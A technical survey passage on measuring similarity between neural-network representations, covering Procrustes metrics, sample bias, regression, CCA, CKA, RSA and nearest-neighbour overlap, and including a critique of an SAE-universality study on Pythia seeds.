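A researcher with dozens of models usually wants to cluster them or map them so that similar models lie close together. This requires a distance that behaves consistently across all pairs. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, worked out conditions under which an alignment gives such a distance, called a metric. A metric is zero only for models that count as equivalent, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

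Williams and colleagues prove that the smallest distance after alignment is a metric if the allowed maps preserve distances and form a group. In a group, each map can be undone by another allowed map, and applying two allowed maps in succession gives another allowed map. The set of all orthogonal maps meets these conditions, and so does the set of permutations. For clouds of norm 1, the angle in the table is also a metric. They call distances of this kind generalised shape metrics and include versions that partly whiten the activations first.

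Orthogonal Procrustes is symmetric because its maps can be undone, so rotating B onto A leaves the same misfit as rotating A onto B. Ordinary linear regression isn't guaranteed to be symmetric. It can predict the flattened circle perfectly from the full circle by dropping a coordinate, but it can recover only half of the full circle's variance from the flattened one. The result depends on which model is the predictor, so regression doesn't give a single number for placing the two models on a map.

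The triangle inequality holds because an alignment of C to B followed by an alignment of B to A is an allowed alignment of C to A. The best alignment of C to A fits at least as well as this two-step one, whose misfit is at most the sum of the two separate misfits.

Subtracting the similarity from 1 does not give a metric, because the result can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose model B has the ellipse (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0), (0, −1), and model C has the ellipse (1, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2). Each has a similarity of 0.949 to the circle in model A, but their similarity to each other is only 8/10 = 0.8. By this measure, each ellipse is 0.05 from the circle, yet the ellipses are 0.2 apart, about twice what the triangle inequality allows. The angles do satisfy the inequality, since each ellipse is 18.4° from the circle and the ellipses are 36.9° apart, which is exactly double before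 rounding.

Two models can each match a reference model well but match each other less well, which matters for claims of replication. If a shape in model A has a similarity of 0.9 to its counterparts in models B and C, the triangle inequality for angles guarantees only that the similarity between the counterparts in B and C is at least 0.62.

Williams and colleagues also found violations in real data. When they used 1 minus the similarity to compare the activity of 48 brain regions in mice, violations involved 17 of the 1,128 pairs. In the first layer of a large collection of image classifiers, violations affected 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs. Using the angle instead changed how the brain regions clustered, though the two clustering trees were still about 85% similar by the researchers' measure.

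With a proper metric, Williams and colleagues could also place each network at a point in a Euclidean space of about 20 dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between networks. For 2,000 image classifiers, a network's position predicted its test accuracy moderately well, even when the positions came from the first layer. But they note that their metrics do not directly capture topology, such as whether a set of points closes into a loop. Two networks could be near each other in this space even if only one of them had a closed loop.

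The same framework permits stricter comparisons. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) matches individual units instead of rotating the whole space, and extends this to networks of unequal width. It reports that the responses of individual units agree across networks more than chance predicts, even in deep layers. A rotation-invariant score cannot detect this agreement. This limitation matters more for neurons, which have their own nonlinear functions, than for coordinates of the residual stream.

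### Bias from too few inputs

A comparison of two whole layers uses a sample of inputs to represent all possible text, whereas a comparison of the seven weekdays includes every weekday. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ordinary Procrustes similarity tends to be too high when it is estimated from a sample. The algorithm fits Q to the sampled inputs, including coincidences that would not recur in a new sample. The error is largest when the true similarity is low.

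They calculate the size of the error for two unrelated networks whose coordinates are independent and have equal variance. The true similarity is 0, but for width d and a much larger number of inputs N, the expected score is about

(8/3π) × √(d/N) ≈ 0.85 × √(d/N).

At GPT-2 small's width of 768, this gives an error of about 0.24 for 10,000 inputs and 0.07 for 100,000. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs. If the width doubles, keeping the error the same takes twice as many inputs in this example and up to four times as many under the paper's general upper bound.

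The formula assumes many more inputs than coordinates, so it does not apply to the seven weekdays, but the risk of fitting coincidences is even greater for them. Seven independent random vectors in 768 dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, so a rotation can align one such set almost exactly with another, scoring above 0.99. A score for a small set of points therefore needs to be calibrated against the scores expected by chance.

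Pospisil and colleagues measured the bias in two ResNet-50 image classifiers, using 100 neurons from each network's penultimate layer. They treated the score from 432,064 images as the true value and compared it with scores from small samples. In the worst case, the small-sample score was about three times too high, and the excess shrank slowly as they added images. The bias also varied with the effective dimensionality of the activations (the participation ratio defined earlier), with a correlation of −0.31 across repeated draws of neurons with 50 images. One pair of models may therefore seem more alike than another only because the variance in their activations is spread differently.

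The correction estimates the sum of the singular values of C, the true XᵀY averaged over all possible inputs. This sum equals the trace of the square root of CCᵀ. A single input gives a very noisy estimate of C, but estimates from different inputs have independent errors, so their products give unbiased estimates of the traces of CCᵀ, (CCᵀ)² and higher powers. The method then combines these trace estimates using a polynomial that approximates the square root, with coefficients chosen to balance the remaining bias against the variance.

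The corrected estimate varies much more from sample to sample than the ordinary score. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, the researchers compared groups of 40 neurons using 400 images. When they arranged the data so that the true similarity was 0, the correction gave the right answer and the ordinary score was too high. When the true similarity was 1, the ordinary score was more accurate, and the corrected estimate's confidence intervals covered nearly the full range from 0 to 1. The correction is therefore most useful for checking whether a modest similarity is real.

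A simpler check is to fit Q on some inputs and compute tr(XᵀYQ) on held-out inputs, normalised in the same way. No fixed Q can score higher on the whole population than the population's best Q, so the held-out score tends to fall below the true similarity. On average, the true similarity lies between the held-out and in-sample scores, and a large gap between them shows that the researcher needs more inputs.

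### One rotation between Pythia seeds

McCann tested the fitted rotations between Pythia-70m seeds by checking whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed worked on another. The autoencoder's encoder computes which features are active in an activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by summing one direction for each active feature. McCann scored the rebuilt activations by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse than that.

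Without alignment, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven places in the residual stream, and it was negative throughout the later layers. Fitting one rotation per pair of seeds at each place raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. The 0.025 margin mentioned earlier came from a much smaller transformer trained to match brackets, where rotation raised the average explained variance to between 0.976 and 0.990.

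McCann concludes that the seeds learn the same features in rotated coordinates, but the reconstruction scores are weak evidence for this. His LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), reports an explained variance between 0.94 and 0.98 for a baseline of random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. This is presumably the score for reconstructing the noise itself, since independent noise could not predict real activations. The paper gives the same figures for the bracket-matching model but no corresponding baseline for Pythia.

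An autoencoder that reconstructs such noise well is responding mostly to the covariance of its input, or how much the activations vary in each direction. A rotation could restore the covariance without matching any features. If the two seeds have the same variances along their principal components, rotating each component of one onto the corresponding component of the other would make the covariances equal, even if tokens that lie close together in one seed lay far apart in the other. The autoencoder might then work well on the rotated activations. McCann could test this by fitting such a rotation, or by fitting Procrustes to shuffled rows, and checking whether reconstruction recovers as much, but the paper reports neither control.

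Comparing feature activity token by token gives better evidence. McCann ran the same text through models trained from two seeds and correlated each feature's activity in one with its activity in the other. In Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.075 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards. If the rotation only matched covariances, these correlations would stay near zero, so it recovers some shared structure. But even after rotation, only 15% to 51% of features, depending on the place in the network, had a correlation above 0.5. This is a much weaker match than one would expect from an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99.

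McCann does not report holding out any tokens to score the rotation. The Pythia data consisted of 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens, while a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters. If the fit used all the tokens, the similarity expected by chance is about 0.08 under the formula from Pospisil and colleagues. This is only a rough guide, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the variances are far from equal. It suggests that overfitting is a smaller worry than the covariance problem, but a held-out score would be easy to compute.

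Another result in the paper conflicts with its main claim. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and paired each decoder direction with the most similar one from another seed, without rotating either set. In Pythia's intermediate layers, the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If a uniformly random rotation related the two seeds, their decoder directions should be almost unrelated in the original coordinates. The best match for a direction among 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

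McCann explains this by proposing that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But the encoder reads activations from the same space in which the decoder rebuilds them, so rotating that space should rotate both. Another possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that all the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders changed little during training on so few tokens. The directions would then match because of their shared starting point, and the match would be little evidence about the models. Training two autoencoders from different starting weights on the same seed would help settle this.

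The evidence that the rotation is uniformly random is also limited. McCann measured the distance from the identity matrix and compared the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations with those of random ones, finding no detectable difference in the eigenvalues (p ≈ 1.000). But a rotation fitted to unrelated activations could pass the same test. The eigenvalues of a random rotation also repel one another, so they are spread more evenly than independent draws and the usual p-value is unreliable. The symmetry of the architecture is still a better reason than these tests to expect an arbitrary rotation.

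McCann also compared an early and a final checkpoint of a single training run at layer 3. The final model's autoencoder scored 0.907 on its own activations. Transfer between the checkpoints scored −0.86 without alignment and 0.73 with it, so a rotation accounted for much of the change but not all. The fitted map was 16.81 from the identity, about half the distance between separate seeds, which McCann interprets as half the available range of rotations. This distance corresponds to an average diagonal entry of about 0.72, compared with 1 for no rotation and about 0 for a random one, so by this measure the coordinate axes largely kept their directions during training. McCann warns that this is a single comparison.

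Moving a steering vector between seeds would be a more direct test of whether the rotation preserves function. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann built three from contrasting sets of sentences, such as positive and negative ones, and added them unchanged to other seeds. The vectors changed the other seeds' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed those of the original seed. According to the paper's abstract, a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors between models, but the experiments used only unrotated vectors, and the LessWrong post lists improvement after rotation as an untested prediction.

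## Matching by affine maps and canonical correlation analysis

Under Procrustes alignment, a stretch counts as a difference between two models. Some researchers want to ignore stretches too, because the next layer's weights could absorb them, so they fit an affine map instead. The extra freedom helps them find structure that the models share in distorted form. But it also lets the map fit a small set of points to almost any shape, which is a serious problem when the points are the seven weekdays.

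### Least-squares maps

Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of models A and B, each with m rows, one per input. Finding the matrix F that minimises ‖X − YF‖² is ordinary linear regression, with Y as predictors and X as targets. If YᵀY is invertible, the solution is F = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX. F can stretch, shear or flatten the points, and it need not be square, so the two models can have different widths.

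The usual score is R² = 1 − ‖X − YF‖²/‖X‖², the share of the target's variance that the map reproduces. Each column of X is a point in m-dimensional space, with one coordinate per input. Every column of YF is a linear combination of Y's columns, so least squares projects each column of X onto the subspace that Y's columns span. Kornblith and colleagues show that R² is the share of X's squared length that remains after this projection.

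R² depends on which model is the target, as the flattened circle showed. Stretching the predictor's activations doesn't change R², because their columns still span the same space, but stretching the target's activations changes how much errors in each direction count. Suppose both models contain the same circle of weekdays, but model A's days also differ along a third direction that carries 60% of its variance and has no counterpart in model B. Model A then predicts model B perfectly, while model B explains only 40% of the variance in model A. A researcher who reported only the R² for predicting model B would miss the direction that carries most of model A's variance.

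### Why seven days fit any shape

Suppose we want to map the seven weekday averages in Llama-3.1-8B onto seven points of a circle. Each coordinate of the circle gives seven equations, one per day, in 4,097 unknowns (4,096 coefficients and a shift). Unless the averages satisfy an exact linear relation, the equations have infinitely many exact solutions, and R² is 1. This fit is no evidence that the model contains a circle, because the same averages would fit the scrambled week or seven random positions equally well, and the averages for seven unrelated nouns would also fit the circle of weekdays.

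The column view explains this and also gives the score expected by chance. After centring, each column sums to zero, so the columns lie in a space of m − 1 dimensions, which is six for the weekdays. Once Y's columns span all six, projecting X onto their span leaves X unchanged.

Researchers can make the fit less flexible by keeping only the first k principal components of Y, so that its columns span k of the m − 1 dimensions. If the two models are unrelated and these k dimensions are randomly oriented relative to X, the projection keeps on average k/(m − 1) of the variance in each column of X, which is the expected in-sample R². For seven days (m = 7), this is 0.33 with two components, 0.83 with five and 1 with six.

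Individual scores also vary widely around the average. When the target is a circle and k is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.15, so an R² of 0.6 from two components is less than two standard deviations above chance. A good fit by chance is much less likely with the 150 averages of the counting curve, since six components would explain only 6/149, or 4%, of an unrelated target. But a map from the full width of GPT-2 small could fit any 150 targets exactly, because it has 768 dimensions, more than the 149 needed.

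### Ridge regularisation

Exact fits often depend on tiny differences between activations. Suppose that the days in model B lie almost on a circle, with deviations of about 1% of its radius in the other four directions. A map can send them to the scrambled week only by magnifying these deviations roughly a hundredfold. Ridge regression penalises such maps by minimising

‖X − YF‖² + λ‖F‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is F = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹YᵀX. Along a principal component of Y on which the squared coordinates sum to σ², ridge multiplies the ordinary coefficient by σ²/(σ² + λ). It hardly changes the components with large variance and almost removes those with small variance.

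Ridge reduces the chance score but doesn't remove it. If the seven days vary equally in all six directions and λ equals σ², the map places each point halfway between the mean and its target. The remaining error is half the target's distance from the mean, so R² is still 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75 for unrelated data.

Researchers usually choose λ by testing the map on held-out points. Kornblith and colleagues doubt that this suits a measure of similarity. They accept that a well-chosen penalty improves the map's predictions on new inputs, but argue that it makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous and the estimate dependent on the number of inputs.

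### Leaving out one day

The direct remedy for an exact fit is to test the map on a day that played no part in fitting it. For seven weekdays, the procedure is as follows:

1. Reduce model B's averages to a small number of components, such as two.
2. Set one day aside and fit the map, including its shift, on the other six.
3. Predict where the missing day lies in model A, and record the squared error.
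4. Repeat for each day and add the seven errors.
5. Divide the total by the total error from guessing the mean of the other six days each time, and subtract the result from 1.

A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean.

If model B's two components place the days at the corners of a regular heptagon, we can work out the held-out score without refitting. In least squares, the held-out error for a point equals its in-sample error divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, or how strongly its own target affects its prediction. In the heptagon every day has leverage 1/7 + 2/7 = 3/7, so held-out errors are 1.75 times as large as in-sample errors. Guessing the mean of the other six days gives errors 7/6 times as large as each day's distance from the overall mean. Combining the two gives

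1 − R²(held-out) = 2.25 × (1 − R²(in-sample)).

A perfect match still scores 1, but an in-sample score of 0.9 drops to 0.775, and the chance level of 0.33 drops to −0.5. The scrambled week, whose in-sample R² is 0, drops to −1.25. Any in-sample score below 0.56 becomes negative, so with two components the test separates real matches from chance fairly well.

The test works only if six days determine the seventh, which is not true of some shared geometries. If all seven days are equally far from one another in both models, the geometries are identical and Procrustes gives a similarity of 1. But the missing day differs from the mean of the other six in a direction orthogonal to all the differences among those six. The smallest map that fits the six maps this direction to zero, so it predicts the mean, and the score is 0. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree if, for instance, Sunday differs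 from the other days in a way that they do not differ from one another.

With only seven points, the test is also of limited use for more complex shapes. Six training days span only five dimensions, so an affine map from five components again fits them exactly. The seven errors are not independent, because any two fits share five of their six training days. Like any affine comparison, the test also cannot show that a shape is round.

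Using single prompts instead of averages adds rows without adding days. If the researcher splits the prompts at random, a test prompt about Monday will have other Monday prompts in the training set, so a flexible map can do well by memorising one position per day. The training set must exclude every prompt about the held-out day. The counting curve has a similar problem because the activations for 41 and 43 characters almost determine those for 42. A flexible map can interpolate between them even if the two models have quite different curves, so it is better to hold out a block of neighbouring counts.

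### Model stitching

Researchers can also fit an affine map by its effect on a model's output. In model stitching, they pass activations from the early layers of one model through a trainable affine map and into the later layers of another. They train only the map, usually to minimise the second model's prediction error, and then measure how much worse the combined model performs than the original.

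Stitching ignores differences that the later layers do not use, which is an advantage over R². A good result shows that an affine map can extract the information those layers need from the first model's activations. It provides little evidence about shape, because the map may turn an ellipse into a circle or discard a direction. The map is also trained to make the later layers work, so its output may differ from the activations they normally receive.

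### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which dates from the 1930s, treats the two models alike, whereas regression treats one as predictor and the other as target. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (Wang, Smallwood and colleagues, 2018) describes its use for relating two sets of measurements on the same people, such as brain connectivity and questionnaire answers. CCA finds a weighted sum of the first set and a weighted sum of the second that correlate as highly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Swapping the two sets doesn't change the correlations.

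For two data matrices, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, derive the solution by whitening each cloud and then finding the best rotation:

1. Centre X and Y.
2. Whiten both, giving X̃ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Ỹ = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2). Each cloud now has the same variance in every direction.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition X̃ᵀỸ = USVᵀ. The singular values ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are the canonical correlations.

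Any weighted sum of model A's coordinates, Xw, equals X̃u, where u = (XᵀX)^(1/2)w. Because X̃ is whitened, X̃u has the same length as u. For unit vectors u and v, the correlation between X̃u and Ỹv is therefore uᵀX̃ᵀỸv, and its largest possible value is the first singular value of X̃ᵀỸ. Two weighted sums are uncorrelated when their u vectors are at right angles, so the remaining singular values give the remaining correlations.

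Step 3 is the same as in Procrustes. If both clouds vary in n dimensions, each has norm √n after whitening, so the Procrustes similarity of the whitened clouds is (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)/n. This is the mean canonical correlation, the most common summary score. Some researchers average the squared correlations instead, which gives the R² for predicting the whitened X from Y.

In the four-point example, whitening the ellipse shrinks its long axis until the points lie on a circle. Both canonical correlations are then 1, so the ellipse gets a perfect CCA score. The points in the swapped circle already have equal variance in both directions, so whitening only rescales them. Their canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5.

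| Model B's points | R², predicting A from B | R², predicting B from A | Mean canonical correlation | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ellipse, 2:1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.949 |
| Ellipse, 10:1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.774 |
| Flattened onto a line | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| Perfect circle, two points swapped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The flattened copy scores 1 under CCA because it varies in only one dimension, and the score averages only as many correlations as the lower-dimensional cloud has dimensions. CCA can therefore give a perfect score even when one model's cloud lacks half of the other's dimensions. Researchers should report each cloud's number of dimensions along with the score.

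The 0.5 for the swapped circle also overstates the similarity. With four centred points, the columns lie in a three-dimensional space, where the two planes they span must share a line. One of the two correlations is therefore 1 for any two flat arrangements of four points, so the mean cannot fall below 0.5.

### Correlations that equal one whatever the data

The same overlap is much larger when researchers compare whole layers. With m samples and widths n₁ and n₂, the columns of X and Y span spaces of n₁ and n₂ dimensions inside a space of m dimensions. If n₁ + n₂ > m, these two spaces must share at least n₁ + n₂ − m dimensions. Any vector in the shared part is a weighted sum of X's columns and also of Y's columns, so it gives a correlation of exactly 1. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) stress in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*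 that these correlations carry no information about the true ones.

With 1,000 prompts and models of width 512 and 768, 280 of the 512 canonical correlations equal 1. Centring confines the columns to 999 dimensions, which raises this count to 281. The mean correlation is therefore at least 281/512, or 0.55, for any two models. For unrelated models, the expected mean squared correlation is 768/999, or 0.77.

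More samples remove the spurious correlations of exactly 1 but leave a large upward bias. Song and colleagues simulated two data sets of 20 dimensions each with only three true correlations, of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Even with 200 samples, the other 17 estimates were so far above zero that one could not tell from a plot how many correlations were real. For two unrelated data sets with the same dimensions and number of samples, random-matrix theory predicts a largest canonical correlation of about 0.6.

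When a layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs, switching to another affine-invariant score does not help. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score s that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same value for every such layer of a given width, provided its activations are linearly independent. Let X and Y be two layers of width n with m independent rows each, where n ≥ m. Add n − m further rows to each so that both become invertible square matrices X′ and Y′, and let D = X′⁻¹Y′. D is invertible and X′D = Y′, and the first m rows of this equation say that XD = Y. For any third layer Z, it follows that

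s(X, Z) = s(XD, Z) = s(Y, Z).

A trained layer and a matrix of random numbers therefore get the same score. With centred data, m − 1 independent rows are enough for the argument, because the last row is the negative of the sum of the others.

The weekdays illustrate this theorem geometrically. Whitening the seven centred weekday averages in their six dimensions always produces seven equidistant points. A circle, a noisy line and seven random points all become this same figure, so CCA gives six correlations of 1. The researcher has to reduce the number of dimensions before whitening, and the score depends on that choice.

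### How whitening can hide a shape

With plenty of inputs, CCA can make the opposite error and give a low score to models that share a prominent shape. Suppose two models each vary in 50 dimensions. A shared circle accounts for 90% of the variance in both, and the other 48 dimensions contain small, independent noise. The Procrustes similarity is 0.9. Whitening scales up each noise direction to have the same variance as the circle's directions. Two canonical correlations are 1 and the other 48 are near 0, so the mean is about 0.04. A plot of all 50 correlations would reveal the circle.

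Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to avoid this by discarding small principal components first. The researcher keeps enough components of each model to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and then averages the canonical correlations. In the 50-dimensional example, a 90% threshold keeps only the circle and gives a score of 1. The usual 99% threshold also keeps 44 of the noise directions, and the score is again 0.04.

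Song and colleagues prove that a threshold that keeps more components never lowers any estimated correlation. The mean may still fall, because the extra components add new correlations to the average. In another of their simulations, with 30 samples, each data set contained three signals that were correlated with the other set and two stronger signals that were not. Keeping five components worked best, because keeping fewer lost part of the true correlation and keeping more overestimated it. Keeping too few components can also remove part of the shape, such as the weekday ring that Gupta and colleagues found in the second and third components, behind the hour of the day.

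In projection-weighted CCA, Morcos and colleagues keep all the correlations but weight them differently. Each correlation ρᵢ has a corresponding weighted sum of model A's coordinates, and the vector hᵢ lists that sum's values across the inputs. The weight of ρᵢ is Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where xⱼ is the j-th column of X, so directions that account for more of the original activations get more weight. On artificial data with a shared signal and unshared noise, adding noise dimensions sharply lowered the plain mean of the correlations, lowered the SVCCA score less, and changed the weighted mean little.

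In the 50-dimensional example with randomly oriented coordinates, this weighting gives about 0.38, well above 0.04 but far below 0.9. The noise directions still count for a lot because there are 48 of them and a direction's weight depends on its standard deviation. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns the score into the regression R², which is 0.9 here. Like regression, projection-weighted CCA is asymmetric, because its weights come from only one of the models.

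The choice of average can affect conclusions about trained networks. Morcos and colleagues trained five image classifiers on correct labels and five on a fixed set of random labels, which the networks could only memorise. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The plain mean gave broadly the same result, but only the weighted mean showed that the networks trained on correct labels became more similar again in the final two layers.

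### Between CCA and Procrustes

Williams and colleagues connect the two methods with a single parameter α between 0 and 1. They replace each centred data matrix X with

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

and then find the best rotation. At α = 0 this is full whitening, which gives CCA, and at α = 1 it changes nothing, which gives Procrustes. Values above 0 keep the calculation stable when some directions have almost no variance, much as ridge does.

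The effect of an intermediate α depends on the units of the activations. If the coordinates along a direction have length σ, the formula changes that length to ασ + 1 − α. When σ is large, the first term dominates and there is little whitening. At α = 0.5, the 2:1 ellipse scores 0.975 against the circle with the coordinates given earlier, but 0.953 if all activations are ten times larger. Scaling both clouds to norm 1 first makes results comparable across layers and models.

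Comparisons that allow a wider range of maps also need more data. In Williams and colleagues' experiments on convolutional image networks, distances that allow any linear map needed more inputs to settle than distances that allow only rotations.

### What looser maps add in trained networks

If trained models' representations often differed by large stretches, affine maps should fit much better than rotations on held-out inputs. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared these maps and permutations of single units in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025), using image classifiers trained from different seeds. They fitted each map on four fifths of the inputs and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations on the rest. Linear maps scored highest, but only modestly above rotations, and permutations scored lowest. The same held for copies of the language model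 Pythia-160m, with sentences from a standard set as inputs.

They conclude that rotations and reflections account for most of the alignable structure, which supports using Procrustes for claims about shape. But the small gap between the linear and Procrustes scores does not rule out moderate stretches, which lower a Procrustes score very little, as with the 2:1 ellipse. Overfitting also narrows the gap, because an unpenalised linear map has more coefficients to fit than a rotation and so loses more on held-out inputs. A score for a whole layer mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance, so a circle that accounts for 1% of the variance could be badly stretched in one model without visibly changing the score.

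The gap between the methods is sometimes large. Kapoor and colleagues found that linear maps did substantially better than rotations in brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 images. They suggest that anatomical differences between people, or errors in marking out brain regions, may be responsible.

Better prediction does not necessarily help to tell models apart. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different seeds and checked whether each layer was most similar to the same layer in the other copies. Regression picked the right layer 45% of the time, projection-weighted CCA 11%, and the plain mean canonical correlation 1.4%, which is worse than guessing. The first layers of these networks have about 16,000 activations per image, and with 50,000 images the chance R², k/(m − 1), is about a third. Since wider layers have higher chance scores,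 a wide layer can appear to be the best match for every layer.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, point out that these comparisons used no held-out data, so overfitting may explain the failure. A second experiment by Kornblith and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared translation transformers on 75,804 tokens, far more than the width, and the mean canonical correlation identified the right layer in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on where in the layer they took the activations.

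Testing on held-out data may still not be enough to identify the right model. Avitan and Golan took 20 image models and 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictured objects was the odd one out. For each model, they fitted a linear map so that similarities between the mapped activations predicted the judgements. They then used one fitted model at a time to generate artificial judgements, with as much random variation as people show. They refitted all 20 models to these judgements and checked whether the model that had generated them was the best at predicting judgements about new images, as it should be if the method works.

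The model that had generated the data was correctly identified in fewer than 80% of simulations, even with 4.2 million training judgements, and in fewer than half with 100,000. Reducing every model to 500 principal components did not help, so unequal widths did not explain the errors. More flexible maps consistently predicted the human judgements better but identified the right model less often. Data-generating models were harder to identify when the map had changed their geometry a lot.

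Holding out data stops a map from memorising points, but the map can still make two different geometries match. For example, an affine map can perfectly predict new points on the ellipse from the circle, and vice versa. The effect may be smaller for comparisons between networks, because an activation is a long list of exact numbers, while a human judgement is a noisy choice among three options. Avitan and Golan cite earlier work by Han and colleagues in which regression with held-out data identified most, but not all, network architectures from noiseless activations.

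## Comparing pairwise relations with kernels and distances

Procrustes, regression and CCA all relate the coordinates of one model to those of the other. A researcher can avoid this step by describing each model by the relations among its inputs. For N inputs, these relations form an N × N table whose entry (i, j) is, for example, the distance between the activations for inputs i and j. The seven weekdays give a 7 × 7 table in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, although the models have different widths. The entry for Monday and Thursday describes the same pair of days in both tables, so the researcher can compare the tables entry by entry. Klabunde and colleagues describe this as a common way to avoid alignment. A mislabelled day still distorts the comparison, because it puts a whole row and column of the table in the wrong place.

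### What the tables keep and what they lose

Most tables contain either inner products or distances. For a centred data matrix X, the table of inner products is K = XXᵀ. Rotating the activations does not change it, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The squared distances follow from the inner products by a formula that *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) uses to define several similarity scores at once:

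D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij.

We can also convert D back to K by subtracting D's row and column means, adding back the overall mean and multiplying by −1/2, so the two tables contain the same information.

Harvey and colleagues point out that two point clouds have the same distance table exactly when a shift and a rotation or reflection can make them coincide. The table therefore keeps the cloud's whole shape and loses only its position and orientation in activation space.

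But researchers often need the orientation. To move a steering vector from model A to model B, or to delete from B the plane that corresponds to A's weekday circle, they need a map between the two activation spaces. They also need one to predict where a held-out day should lie in the other model. Even a high score computed from two tables does not provide this map. A researcher who finds a high score can fit a Procrustes rotation to the same points afterwards, but this brings back the problems of Procrustes.

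### Centred kernel alignment

Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the inner-product tables of two centred data matrices. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

where each sum covers every entry of the table. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long list of numbers. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

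Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA for comparing neural networks, show that the numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. CKA is therefore

(s₁² + s₂² + …) / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values that Procrustes adds up without squaring. Squaring gives extra weight to the directions in which the points vary most. CKA is also related to CCA. It takes every pair of principal components, one from each model, squares the correlation between them and weights the result by the product of their variances, which CCA ignores.

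This weighting made a large difference when Kornblith and colleagues matched layers between convolutional networks. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, and regression only 45%. The weighting also has drawbacks. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites work by Davari and colleagues in which shifting a subset of the points changed CKA arbitrarily without changing the network's behavior.

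A Gaussian kernel replaces each inner product with

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for activations much further apart than σ, so the bandwidth σ sets the scale of the comparison. The researcher centres the resulting table by its row and column means and then applies the same CKA formula. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between the inputs' activations, which makes the score independent of the activations' overall size. Fractions of 0.4 and 0.8 identified layers about as well as linear CKA did, but 0.2 lowered the accuracy to 80.6%. For very large σ, the Gaussian version approaches linear CKA.

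### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with models. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, gives the general recipe. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity or distance between activations, computes the table for each model, and writes the N(N − 1)/2 entries on one side of the diagonal as a list. A second function then compares the two lists. The most common choice is Spearman's rank correlation:

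RSA = correlation of the ranks of D^A_ij and D^B_ij over all pairs i < j.

The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the distances, not on their sizes.

The choice of distance determines which transformations leave the RSA score unchanged. Rotations don't change Euclidean distances. Many studies instead use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the coordinates of two activations. It subtracts each activation's average coordinate, as LayerNorm does, so a rotation can change the score if it moves the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

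### Overlap of nearest neighbours

The fourth measure discards nearly all the distances. For each input i, the researcher lists the k inputs with the closest activations in model A, N_A(i), and does the same in model B. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

overlap = (1/Nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|, summed over the N inputs.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) chose this measure after CKA showed only a very weak trend of alignment between models. They considered CKA's definition of alignment too strict for their purpose. With k = 10, they found that better language models shared more nearest neighbors with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that this trend weakened when the comparison used more inputs.

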